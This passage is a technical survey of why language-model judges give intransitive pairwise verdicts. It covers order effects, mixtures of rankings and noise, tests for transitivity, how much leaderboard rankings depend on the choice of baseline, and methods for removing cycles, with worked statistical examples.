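A cycle that strong needs another explanation, such as a judge whose criterion depends on which pair it is comparing. The judge might always choose A over B for safety, B over C for practicality and C over A for honesty. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles to produce this pattern in people. Neighboring gambles differed so little in their chance of winning that people could ignore the difference and choose the larger prize, but the difference between the first and last gambles was too large to ignore.

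However, noise can also produce a mixture of rankings. If the judge adds random noise to its score for each response and picks the higher total, each draw of the noise gives a ranking of the responses. The Bradley–Terry model can be described this way, so it is also a mixture of rankings. With conflicting standards, the rankings would form separate clusters instead of scattering around one center as they do with ordinary noise.

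Pairwise percentages can hide the difference between conflicting standards and noise. A judge that ranks three responses A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half picks each response 50% of the time in every pair, and so does a judge that uses all six possible rankings equally often.

### Cycles from the order of presentation

An order effect can also produce a majority cycle that more runs won't remove. Suppose the judge's underlying ranking is C best, B next and A worst, with one point of log-odds between neighbors, and the response shown first gets a bonus of 1.5 points. The evaluator always shows each pair in alphabetical order. A then beats B 62% of the time, and B beats C equally often, because the bonus outweighs a one-point disadvantage. C's advantage over A is two points, more than the bonus, so C beats A 62% of the time.

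Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this cycle. B then beats A 65% of the time, C beats B 65%, and C beats A 80%, which matches the underlying order. This works when the bonus is the same for every pair. Some of the effect may remain if, for example, the judge favors the first position only for long responses.

Xu and colleagues compared verdicts across the two orders to examine how much of the intransitivity in their AlpacaEval tests came from position. They called a question "consistent" if the judge favored the same response in both orders on all three pairs, and "ambiguous" otherwise. Non-transitive verdicts were much more common on ambiguous questions, and they became more common as the judge's probabilities shifted more between the two orders.

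For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which mostly chose by position, more than 96% of questions were ambiguous. GPT-4-Turbo also gave non-transitive verdicts on some consistent questions. Xu and colleagues attribute these verdicts to the judge's own reasoning, and suggest that it may apply hidden criteria in a rock-paper-scissors pattern when responses are close in quality. They reached this explanation by elimination and did not test for the criteria directly. Their count includes patterns with ties, so some of these cases may be near-ties rather than full cycles.

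Averaging the verdicts from both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases for GPT-4-Turbo than showing each pair in one random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it gave slightly more, because averaging created many ties. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4-Turbo's position bias but made its verdicts less transitive. Reducing order effects therefore doesn't necessarily reduce cycles.

### Evidence for more than one order

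The most direct evidence for the mixture explanation comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 options on each of four tasks. In the two factual tasks, the models chose which US city has more people and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. In the two subjective tasks, they chose which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The car cases came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars.

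Each model compared every pair several times under four versions of the prompt and in both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels. The models could not declare a tie.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether noise around a single order could explain the results. They sorted the options by average win rate and, for each triad, measured how far the top option's win rate over the bottom one fell short of what strong transitivity requires. Sampling noise alone makes the average shortfall positive. To estimate how large noise alone would make it, they fitted a rising curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the gap between the two options' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 sets of results from the curve.

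The actual shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each combination of prompt and presentation order separately. On the Moral Machine cases, the excess was typically 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model.

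They then fitted a model with up to five Bradley–Terry orders, each with its own weight and its own rate of random choices. To summarize the result, they calculated an effective number of orders:

k = exp(−Σ π_i ln π_i)

where π_i is the weight on order i. Two equally weighted orders give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give 1.4.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
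| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The same analysis of people's answers to the Moral Machine cases gave 2.57 orders. The largest, with 59% of the weight, prioritized children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, prioritized doctors, executives and people obeying the law. Gemma 4 31B's single order resembled the largest human order, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's two main orders matched neither human order and had no obvious interpretation.

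To check that the extra orders were not causing overfitting, Chawla and colleagues hid all the verdicts on a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden verdicts at least as well as a single order did. The improvement was largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

### Other explanations for the same results

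The results for city populations show that several fitted orders don't necessarily reflect several standards. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orders, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver third, while its main order ranked it 41st. There is only one way to count residents, so these orders reflect confusion about particular cities, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, if a judge assessing harm repeatedly misread one response in the same way, the fitted orders would look like a moral disagreement.

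The fitted number of orders also does not track the size of the violations. In all eight combinations of model and task where the fitted number was 1.00, the test still rejected a single order with identically distributed noise. OLMo 3 had one fitted order on half-lives and an excess of about 8 percentage points, while GPT-OSS 20B had nearly four on the Moral Machine and an excess of under 3 points. So in some cases, either something other than several orders is causing the violations or the fitting procedure is missing orders that exist.

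High counts may also be unreliable. The model allowed at most five orders, and it was less accurate on artificial data that really had five, so DeepSeek's count of 4.89 could mean that five orders were too few. OLMo 3's count of 4.86 for city populations is also hard to take literally, because the mixture improved prediction little or not at all on that task.

Strong transitivity can fail even when the judge has only one underlying ranking, if its scores are noisier for some responses than for others. Suppose the judge's scores for A and B average 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. C is the noncommittal response, which the judge sometimes reads as balanced and sometimes as evasive, so its score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores are normally distributed, A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at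 least 92% of the time, but A wins only 74% of the time. The average scores still give the order A, B, C, and every majority verdict matches it.

Chawla and colleagues' test supports their conclusion that no single order with independent and identically distributed noise could explain their results. In places they make the broader claim that no single order could, "however noisy". They note that they did not distinguish correlated noise from several orders, and that nobody has independently confirmed the fitted orders.

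Their control for presentation order is weaker than it looks. In each separate analysis, the lower-numbered option in their list came either always first or always second. The alphabetical example above shows that a fixed layout like this can create a cycle from a single underlying ranking. Their main test pooled both layouts, which cancels a constant order effect, but it also pooled four prompts that might each produce a different ranking. Averaging the two layouts separately for each prompt would address both problems.

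A violation of strong transitivity also does not imply a majority cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, whose work Chawla and colleagues adapted for their test, split a set of average winning margins into a part that fits a ranking and a part that goes around in a cycle. Suppose that in the ranking part A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. In the cyclic part, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by an amount c. Adding them gives

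A over B: 1 + c; B over C: 1 + c; A over C: 2 − c

Strong transitivity fails once c exceeds 0.5, but the majority verdicts form a cycle only once c exceeds 2. When c is between 0.5 and 2, the judge has a real cyclic tendency, yet its majority verdicts still fit a ranking.

Even a majority cycle does not prove that a judge has conflicting standards. Suppose its score for A is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, its score for B 1, 6 or 8, and its score for C 3, 5 or 7, all drawn independently. Each response averages 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. These are intransitive dice, which Singh and Davidov mention as a familiar source of cycles. The cycle here comes from noise that is distributed differently for each response, and it occurs without any conflict between the judge's criteria.

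### Gambles and stated prices

Song and colleagues found far fewer violations with older models and weaker conditions. They had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between simple gambles, such as a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 and an 8-in-24 chance of $4.75. They used five sets of five gambles, some of them from Tversky's experiment, and wrote the amounts in six formats. For each combination of model, set and format, they collected 20 choices per pair, ten in each order.

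The study compared weak transitivity and the mixture model with an unrestricted model that allowed any probabilities, and counted a violation when the data favored the unrestricted model by more than about three to one. Only 11 of 600 comparisons met that threshold, ten for the mixture model and one for weak transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, although the gambles were the same in every format.

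This does not contradict the results of Chawla and colleagues, and both could hold even for the same language model. The mixture model allows several orders, and weak transitivity allows many patterns that violate strong transitivity.

The low number of violations is also limited evidence of consistent preferences, because a model that always picked the first gamble would choose each one 50% of the time once both orders were pooled, which easily fits the mixture model. Choices from the base models, which had no such fine-tuning, consistently favored the mixture model, but some of these models may have had no preferences among the gambles to contradict. The base models also had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning.

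Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models against a stricter condition in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, descriptions of a traveler's or tenant's preferences. Some questions asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. Others gave two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. If a model's answers to the first kind of question imply that one flight is worth $40 more than another, its answer to the second kind should also imply a $40 difference.

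They asked each of 300 questions 15 times and looked for a set of dollar values, one per flight, apartment or room, that would reproduce the average answers. They modeled each average answer as the amount implied by the best-fitting values plus a persistent discrepancy. Asking each question more times reduces the random variation in the average but not the discrepancy.

The questions fell into nine groups. All six models failed the joint test of whether every group was consistent, and five failed when each group was tested separately. The remaining error was 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

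The closest equivalent to a cycle came from comparing two offers directly and then through a third. If a model values B at $30 more than A, and C at $20 more than B, it should value C at $50 more than A. Depending on the model, the direct and indirect estimates differed significantly in 6% to 69% of cases. They implied preferences for opposite offers, with statistical support on both sides, in at most 4%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 39% and zero. As with strong and weak transitivity, models were inconsistent about the size of a preference far more often than about its direction.

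Prices given for single items conflicted with the comparisons more often, in 42% to 88% of cases, and supported reversals occurred in 2% to 13%. Sampling noise cannot easily explain gaps that remain in the averages, but a change in question format can. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people might contradict themselves just as often.

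### Testing for a consistent order

Older statistical tests usually assume weak transitivity and look for evidence against it. When such a test finds none, the judge may be transitive or the evaluator may have too little data. An evaluator who wants to rank responses needs positive evidence that an order exists.

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the assumption. The test starts from the premise that weak transitivity fails somewhere, and rejects this premise only if the data are clear enough. For each triad, it measures how strongly the observed win rates count against a cycle in either direction. If the judge has compared each pair n times and x is the observed share of wins, a win rate on the wrong side of 50% for a given cycle contributes

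D(x) = 2n × [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)]

For each triad, the evaluator adds up these contributions in each direction and keeps the smaller total, then takes the smallest of these totals across all triads. A value above 4.23 supports weak transitivity at the 5% level.

Suppose 100 runs of the opening example give 60 wins for A over B, 60 for B over C and 70 for A over C. If the judge had the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, the A–C result would have to be misleading, and it contributes 16.5. If the judge had the reverse cycle, both 60–40 results would have to be misleading, and together they contribute 8.1. The smaller total exceeds the threshold of 4.23, so the evaluator can conclude that the judge has a consistent order. With the same percentages from 50 runs, the smaller total would be 4.03, just below the threshold. In Condorcet's example the smaller total is zero, because every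 pair favors the cycle's direction.

In Toyoda's simulations, with 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, the worst-case rate of false conclusions stayed close to 5% whether there were 3, 10 or 15 things to rank. An earlier method by Haddenhorst and colleagues starts from the same premise but requires every win rate to differ from 50% by a margin fixed in advance. Haddenhorst's method often did better when all the preferences were weak, but its error rate rose well above 5% when two pairs were exactly even.

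One difficult triad is enough to prevent a positive result, so the test will often be inconclusive on sets of similar responses. It also assumes independent calls and the same number of comparisons for every pair. Repeated calls at temperature zero are not independent, since 100 copies of one verdict carry little more information than one. Because the test concerns only weak transitivity, a mixture of orders will pass if one of them dominates. For example, with 70% of the weight on the order A, B, C and 30% on C, B, A, every majority verdict agrees with the first order.

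### Filtering cycles or keeping them

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats cycles as random measurement error. Its judges provide rewards for training, where contradictory verdicts push the model in opposite directions, and even strong judges produced cycles in 5% to 8% of the tests. The paper assumes that the responses have a true ranking and that the judge gives the right verdict on each pair with some fixed probability above one half. A wrong verdict between two responses far apart in the ranking conflicts with the verdicts on the responses between them, so it tends to appear in many cycles. A correct verdict appears in a cycle only if another verdict is wrong. Verdicts in many cycles are therefore more likely to be errors, and removing them should leave a cleaner signal.

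They also found that discarding the conflicting verdicts before training gave a score of 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 51.0 when they reversed those verdicts. They take this as a sign that the judge was uncertain rather than firmly committed to the opposite preference. But scores varied by about one point between training runs, and a higher score from another model acting as judge does not show that the discarded verdicts were wrong.

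The main weakness of the argument is that it assumes a true ranking exists, so any verdict against that ranking counts as an error. An evaluator of contested questions needs to find out whether there is such a ranking. Liu and colleagues do say that cycles usually indicate random error when an evaluation has a single dimension, which leaves open what cycles indicate when a judge must weigh safety against honesty.

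The assumption of a fixed error rate also matters, because real judges are most often inconsistent when two responses are close. A wrong verdict between neighbors in the ranking may create no cycle, so a filter would miss it. The verdicts that create the most cycles reverse a large difference in rank, and these are the least likely to be caused by noise if the judge repeats them.

Cycles are most worth keeping when they come from competing standards that people recognize. Pokharel and colleagues point out that housing allocation rules often give priority to the most vulnerable households, while the results agencies use to assess their workers favor the households that would benefit most. If a judge alternates between these standards, its cycles reflect a real conflict in the task. Removing them would produce a consistent ranking but hide that nobody had decided between need and benefit.

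Chawla and colleagues add that a user normally receives one answer, not an average. If the judge uses one moral ranking 60% of the time and a conflicting ranking 40% of the time, the average describes neither kind of answer.

Evaluators can keep a record of conflicting verdicts without accepting them. Pokharel and colleagues argue that when a judge's preferences contain many cycles, a person's place in the queue depends on how the system happens to resolve them, which is unfair even if no group does worse on average. An evaluator can send such cases back to whoever wrote the criteria, or report that the responses have no settled order. Evaluators have much less reason to preserve the disagreement when a criterion has an answer key, as factual accuracy does, although a persistent cycle may still reveal a specific misunderstanding.

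### Data that would separate the explanations

An evaluator can tell many of these causes apart by changing one condition at a time on the questions that produced cycles.

| Possible cause | Majority over many runs, one layout | After averaging both orders | With one criterion named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical noise around one order | Cycle disappears | No cycle | No cycle |
| Constant order effect | Cycle can remain | Cycle disappears | Cycle can remain in one layout |
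| Noise that differs between responses | Cycle usually disappears, but strong transitivity can fail | Little change | Little change, unless the criterion settles how to read the response |
| Standards drawn at random | Cycle can remain, averaging at most two-thirds | Little change | Cycle disappears, and different criteria give different orders |
| Standard that depends on the pair | Cycle can remain at any strength | Little change | Cycle disappears |

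Naming a criterion is the most informative of these changes. In the car keys example, the evaluator could ask separately which response best protects other people, which is most honest, and which burdens the carer least. If each question produces a stable ranking, and the rankings conflict in a way that could produce the original cycle, conflicting standards are a plausible cause. If the cycle remains when the judge considers only honesty, a conflict between honesty and safety cannot explain it. Gupta and Kumar's judges produced cycles even when asked about a single quality such as coherence or fluency, so at least some cycles do not require more than one named criterion.

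Naming a criterion may also make a close comparison less close, which would remove cycles caused by noise. The evaluator can check for this by comparing win rates before and after the criterion is named. If all three pairs rose from near 50% to near 90%, the new prompt may have just given the judge an easier question. A factual task with similarly close pairs would show how often noise and confusion produce the same pattern without conflicting values.

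The judge's written reasoning provides separate evidence. Someone who cannot see the verdicts can label each reasoning text by the consideration it relies on most. If the mixture explanation is right, the judge should prefer A to both B and C when its reasoning relies mostly on safety, and B to both A and C when it relies mostly on honesty. If the labels do not predict the verdicts, the fitted orders probably have little to do with those standards. Chawla and colleagues suggest analyzing reasoning texts, or the model's internal activity, to validate their orders. Written reasoning may not reflect what determined the verdict, so labels that predict the verdicts would support the mixture explanation without proving it.

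The evaluator can also ask the judge many times to rank all three responses in a single call. Unlike pairwise percentages, these rankings can distinguish a judge that alternates between A, B, C and C, B, A from one that draws all six orders equally often. The evaluator should rotate the responses through all six orders in the prompt, since position in a list can influence the result. Showing all three together may also change which differences affect the judge's ranking.

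For one question with three responses, running each pair 100 times in each order takes 600 calls. Repeating these calls once for each of three named criteria brings the total to 2,400. It makes sense to start with the ordinary prompt and test the criteria only on questions whose cycles remain after both repetition and averaging over the two orders.

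## Building a ranking from inconsistent verdicts

Many leaderboards compare every system with one fixed opponent, called the baseline, and rank the systems by how often they beat it. This requires few comparisons, but it works only if the judge's preferences are transitive. Suppose a judge prefers system A to B on 60% of questions, B to C on 60%, and C to A on 60%. If a system's win rate against itself counts as 50%, C ranks first when A is the baseline, A ranks first when B is the baseline, and B ranks first when C is the baseline.

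| Baseline | Win rates | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, A 50%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, B 50%, C 40% | A, B, C |
| C | B 60%, C 50%, A 40% | B, C, A |

### How much the baseline matters

Xu and colleagues measured how much a ranking depends on the choice of baseline, using 20 systems, AlpacaEval's questions and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They made each system the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only four systems held the same position in all of them. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the systems.

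Majority cycles cannot explain this, because no trio of systems formed one. The win rates conflicted only in size. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds add up, so GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus:

ln(0.50/0.50) + ln(0.68/0.32) = 0 + 0.75 = ln(0.68/0.32)

It actually won 72%. The two OpenAI models are level when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo leads by four points when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

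A perfectly consistent judge could also produce such gaps, which Xu and colleagues treat as non-transitivity in the judge. Suppose A beats C 72% of the time on every question, while B beats A 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly on each question, B ties with A overall but beats C only 59% of the time (96% on one half, 22% on the other). The ranking of A and B then depends on the baseline because of how the systems differ, and a better judge would not change that. With a finite set of questions, chance would also reorder closely matched systems from one baseline to the next.

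### Comparing every pair

In a round-robin tournament the judge compares every system with every other, so no single opponent decides the ranking. Xu and colleagues then fit the Bradley–Terry model by choosing the strengths β that maximize

Σ W_ij × ln(1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))), summed over all ordered pairs

where W_ij is the number of wins for system i over system j. Instead of counting whole wins, they add up the judge's probabilities, so a 51% preference adds almost as much to one side as to the other.

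When every pair meets equally often, this fit puts the systems in the same order as their average win rates against all opponents. It averages over cycles, so in the example above, where every system averages 50%, it gives a three-way tie. The ranking also depends on which systems take part. Adding a near-copy of B gives A two opponents that it usually beats, so A's average rises to 53%, while C's falls to 47%.

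Xu and colleagues compared the fixed-baseline and tournament rankings with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous replies. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, was 0.632 for the fixed baseline and 0.684 for the tournament. Correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers raised these values to 0.821 and 0.863. Out of 190 pairs of systems, the fixed baseline put about 35 in the opposite order to the Arena's and the tournament about 30. With the correction, these counts fell to 17 and 13. The length correction helped much more than the tournament did. The tournament also used both answer orders and repeated calls, which may account for some of its gain.

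For 20 systems, a full tournament needs 190 pairings instead of 19. Xu and colleagues also propose a version with fewer pairings for adding a system to an existing leaderboard. The new system is first compared with one near the middle, and its estimated strength after each match determines the next opponent, much as in a binary search. With 20 systems on the board, this takes five opponents, and the resulting rankings matched the Arena almost as well as those from full tournaments.

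### Run-to-run noise after averaging

Flips between runs partly cancel when an evaluator averages hundreds of verdicts. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the win rate's standard deviation between runs is √(f / (2n)), where f is the flip rate and n is the number of questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a flip rate of 4.94% on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, this standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. Drawing a different 500 prompts would move a win rate near 50% by about 2.2 points.

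In Ayyagari's test of ten systems, Gemini's top system, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. But two Llama models swapped places in four of the ten runs on AlpacaEval, where their win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%.

Other judges gave less stable rankings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on how the evaluator breaks an exact tie in one run. With Sonnet 4.6, the top three stayed the same, but the top five differed in 53% of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed almost none of its verdicts, yet its top five differed in 36% to 56% of pairs because two systems were nearly tied for fifth place. A judge's flip rate is therefore a poor guide to how stable a cutoff will be when it falls between two nearly tied systems. For every judge, the same system came first in all ten runs.

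Ayyagari also tested whether neighboring systems in the ranking differed by more than chance. The test draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and picks one of the ten runs for each prompt. It then recalculates both systems' scores. Two neighbors count as separable if the higher-ranked one stays ahead in at least 95% of 20,000 repetitions. Repeating the test with only the prompts varying, and then with only the runs varying, shows where the uncertainty comes from.

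| Judge and benchmark | Only prompts vary | Only runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena-Hard | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Arena-Hard | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Arena-Hard | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Arena-Hard | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AlpacaEval | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, AlpacaEval | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AlpacaEval | 4 | 2 | 4 |

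*Neighboring pairs, out of nine, that the test could not separate.*

When both the prompts and the judge's verdicts varied, between two and seven of the nine pairs were inseparable. Run-to-run noise added at most one pair to those already unresolved because the set of prompts was finite, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have done little better. A more varied group of ten systems would have fewer near-ties, which would lower these counts. The choice of prompts adds uncertainty only if the ranking is meant to hold for other prompts. If it only needs to hold for these 500, run-to-run noise is the only uncertainty in the table.

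Judges also disagree with each other, which neither kind of noise accounts for. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge that tested them. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. This may be self-preference, but a length limit cut off some answers, and the judges may have treated those differently.

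### Which errors shrink with runs, items or judges

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives a formula for the error in a system's score relative to the other systems' scores:

error variance = V_item/n_i + V_judge/n_j + V_both/(n_i n_j) + V_run/(n_i n_j n_r)

where n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of items, judges and runs. V_item is how much the systems' relative standing varies from item to item, and V_judge is how much it varies from judge to judge. V_both covers a judge's taste for one system on one particular item, and V_run is run-to-run noise. Hard items and harsh judges do not appear in the formula, because they lower every system's score equally.

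| Source of error | More runs | More items | More judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some systems suit some items | No effect | Shrinks | No effect |
| A judge favors some systems | No effect | No effect | Shrinks |
| A judge favors a system on some items | No effect | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Run-to-run noise | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |

If the only judge gives higher scores to long answers, a wordy system will keep its advantage however many questions the evaluator adds. The smallest difference between two systems that an evaluator can reliably detect is about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). With one judge, this threshold never falls below the part contributed by the judge variance, V_judge.

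Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 scores on a 0-to-5 scale. Nine judges scored 14 models, each with three different prompts, three times per item. Applying the formula to the MT-Bench results shows the effect of quadrupling an evaluator's budget.

| Design | Calls per system | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 items, one judge, one run | 30 | 0.63 points |
| 30 items, one judge, four runs | 120 | 0.61 points |
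| 120 items, one judge, one run | 120 | 0.52 points |
| 30 items, four judges, one run | 120 | 0.39 points |

For 120 calls, Anand's own search for the best design gives the same answer of 30 items with four judges and one run each. For 1,080 calls, it gives 108 items with ten judges and one run each. A single run was best at every budget, because adding an item or judge averages out both run-to-run noise and another source of error. Repeated runs are still needed to find out how noisy a judge is or to settle one item's verdict. With only one run per item, the evaluator cannot separate V_run from V_both.

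These figures probably overstate the value of extra judges, because the nine included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. Anand measures reliability as the share of variance in the systems' scores that reflects real differences between them. On MT-Bench, the reliability of one judge with unlimited items would be only 0.60 if the pool included all nine judges, but 0.80 if it included only the six current ones. Even so, many published improvements are too small to detect. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale, and all were below the 0.54 points that one judge can detect with the benchmark's 80 questions.

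Changing the prompt can help as much as adding judges. When Anand switched from a generic scoring prompt to MT-Bench's own, which uses a ten-point scale and includes reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Asking for pairwise verdicts raised the single-judge limit to 0.99, though this estimate comes from only 11 systems.

However, the pairwise test compared every system with the same baseline, GPT-4o-mini. The judges agreed on how often each system beat that model, but the test doesn't show whether the ranking would stay the same with a different baseline. A system also won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first. That is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so always showing the baseline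 first would not make the comparison fair.

An evaluation can use several judges without multiplying the number of judge calls. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) assign judges in rotation, so that each response gets one score and each judge scores equally often. If one judge is generous to a system and another is harsh, those tendencies cancel in the average. They tested this on MT-Bench with five models that also served as the judges. They gave every method five judge calls per question and compared its ranking with the one obtained when all the judges scored all the responses.

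| Method | Top system differs from the full panel's |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% of trials |
| A random judge for each response | 33% |
| All five judges on one response | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% |

Rotating the judges works better than having all five score one response, because it covers five responses per question with the same number of judgments. Accuracy is measured as agreement with the panel, so a bias that all five judges share would not show up as an error.

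### Methods that change the verdicts

An evaluator can also try to remove contradictions before building the ranking. The simplest method is to average the verdicts over both answer orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this reduced non-transitive verdicts for GPT-4-Turbo but not for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

TrustJudge, proposed by Wang and colleagues, uses the judge's probabilities instead of its printed verdicts. In pointwise judging, it averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives a response a 62% chance of a 3 and a 38% chance of a 4, the printed score will usually be 3, but the average is 3.38. A response with a 95% chance of a 3 and a 5% chance of a 4 averages 3.05, so the two responses no longer tie.

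In pairwise judging, TrustJudge adds up each outcome's probability across the two answer orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge's probabilities with A first are 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for a tie. With B first, they are 35%, 45% and 20%. The printed verdicts are A in the first order and B in the second, which the usual method records as a tie. The totals are 95 for A, 75 for B and 30 for a tie, so TrustJudge picks A.

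This needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, the probabilities reflect only that run's reasoning.

A third approach treats the verdicts as a graph, with an arrow from each preferred response to the one it beat, and removes arrows until no cycles remain. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first combine the graphs of several judges, weighting each arrow by its net support. They then look for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle, using an approximation because finding the exact minimum can take too long on large graphs. Each response's rank depends on how many others it beats directly or through a chain of wins. The published version, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple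 Evaluators* (2026), renames the method PGED.

ELSPR, by Yu and colleagues, applies a similar idea to the data used to train a judge. Within each cluster of responses that contains a contradiction, it ranks the responses by number of wins and discards the verdicts that do not fit that ranking. This removed about 20% of Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Yu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rest.

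### Accuracy or only consistency

All three methods made verdicts more consistent by a wide margin, but the gains in accuracy were much smaller.

| Method | Inconsistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TrustJudge, Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% to 4.4% of sets of five | 80.4% to 81.6%, against labels that people had checked |
| PGED, three small judges | All cycles removed by design | 54.9% to 56.1%, average over five benchmarks |
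| ELSPR, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3% to 50.5% of responses in inconsistent clusters | 66.5% to 67.1%, against human votes |

TrustJudge's gain in pairwise accuracy may come from breaking ties rather than from better judgment. The method it replaces turns conflicting verdicts into ties, and a tie counts as wrong whenever the label is not a tie. Replacing those ties with coin flips would also raise accuracy, because half the guesses would be right. The largest gain was 6.9 points, for Llama 3.2 3B, and coin flips could match it if those ties made up 14% of the pairs. A fair test would compare TrustJudge with random tie-breaking.

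TrustJudge did not improve the scores much either. On the five-point scale, its score was closer than the ordinary score to the human-checked one 50.3% of the time for GPT-4o, 51.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and only 45.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Conflicts between scores and pairwise verdicts still fell by 5 to 8 percentage points for all three judges.

The evidence that removing cycles improves accuracy is better, because four of the five benchmarks used to test PGED have answer keys or automatic tests. The judges chose the best of ten answers to each question. With three small judges, removing cycles raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.9% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but by less than one point on each of the other four benchmarks. Hu and colleagues also report a better ranking of 30 systems,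 but they measured it against AlpacaEval's leaderboard, which comes from another language-model judge.

ELSPR's improvement in agreement with human votes is hard to distinguish from chance. The gain ranged from zero to 1.2 points across five training sets and averaged 0.6 points, or about four of the test's roughly 650 questions. The gain in consistency was real, since discarding a random 20% of the training data instead had little effect on consistency.

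Using more judges and items has a similar limit. On a set of expert-rated news summaries, Anand went from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The added data mostly gave a more precise estimate of the judges' shared opinion, including any errors they had in common.

### When there is no single order

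Hu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true ranking with high probability if there are enough judges. The proof assumes that a true ranking exists and that each judge independently reverses each preference in it with a probability below one half. Even then, the guarantee is weak for panels of realistic size. With ten responses and an error rate of 30%, guaranteeing 95% success takes about 375 judges. Fewer may be enough in practice because this is a worst-case bound, but real judges also share biases, which violates the independence assumption.

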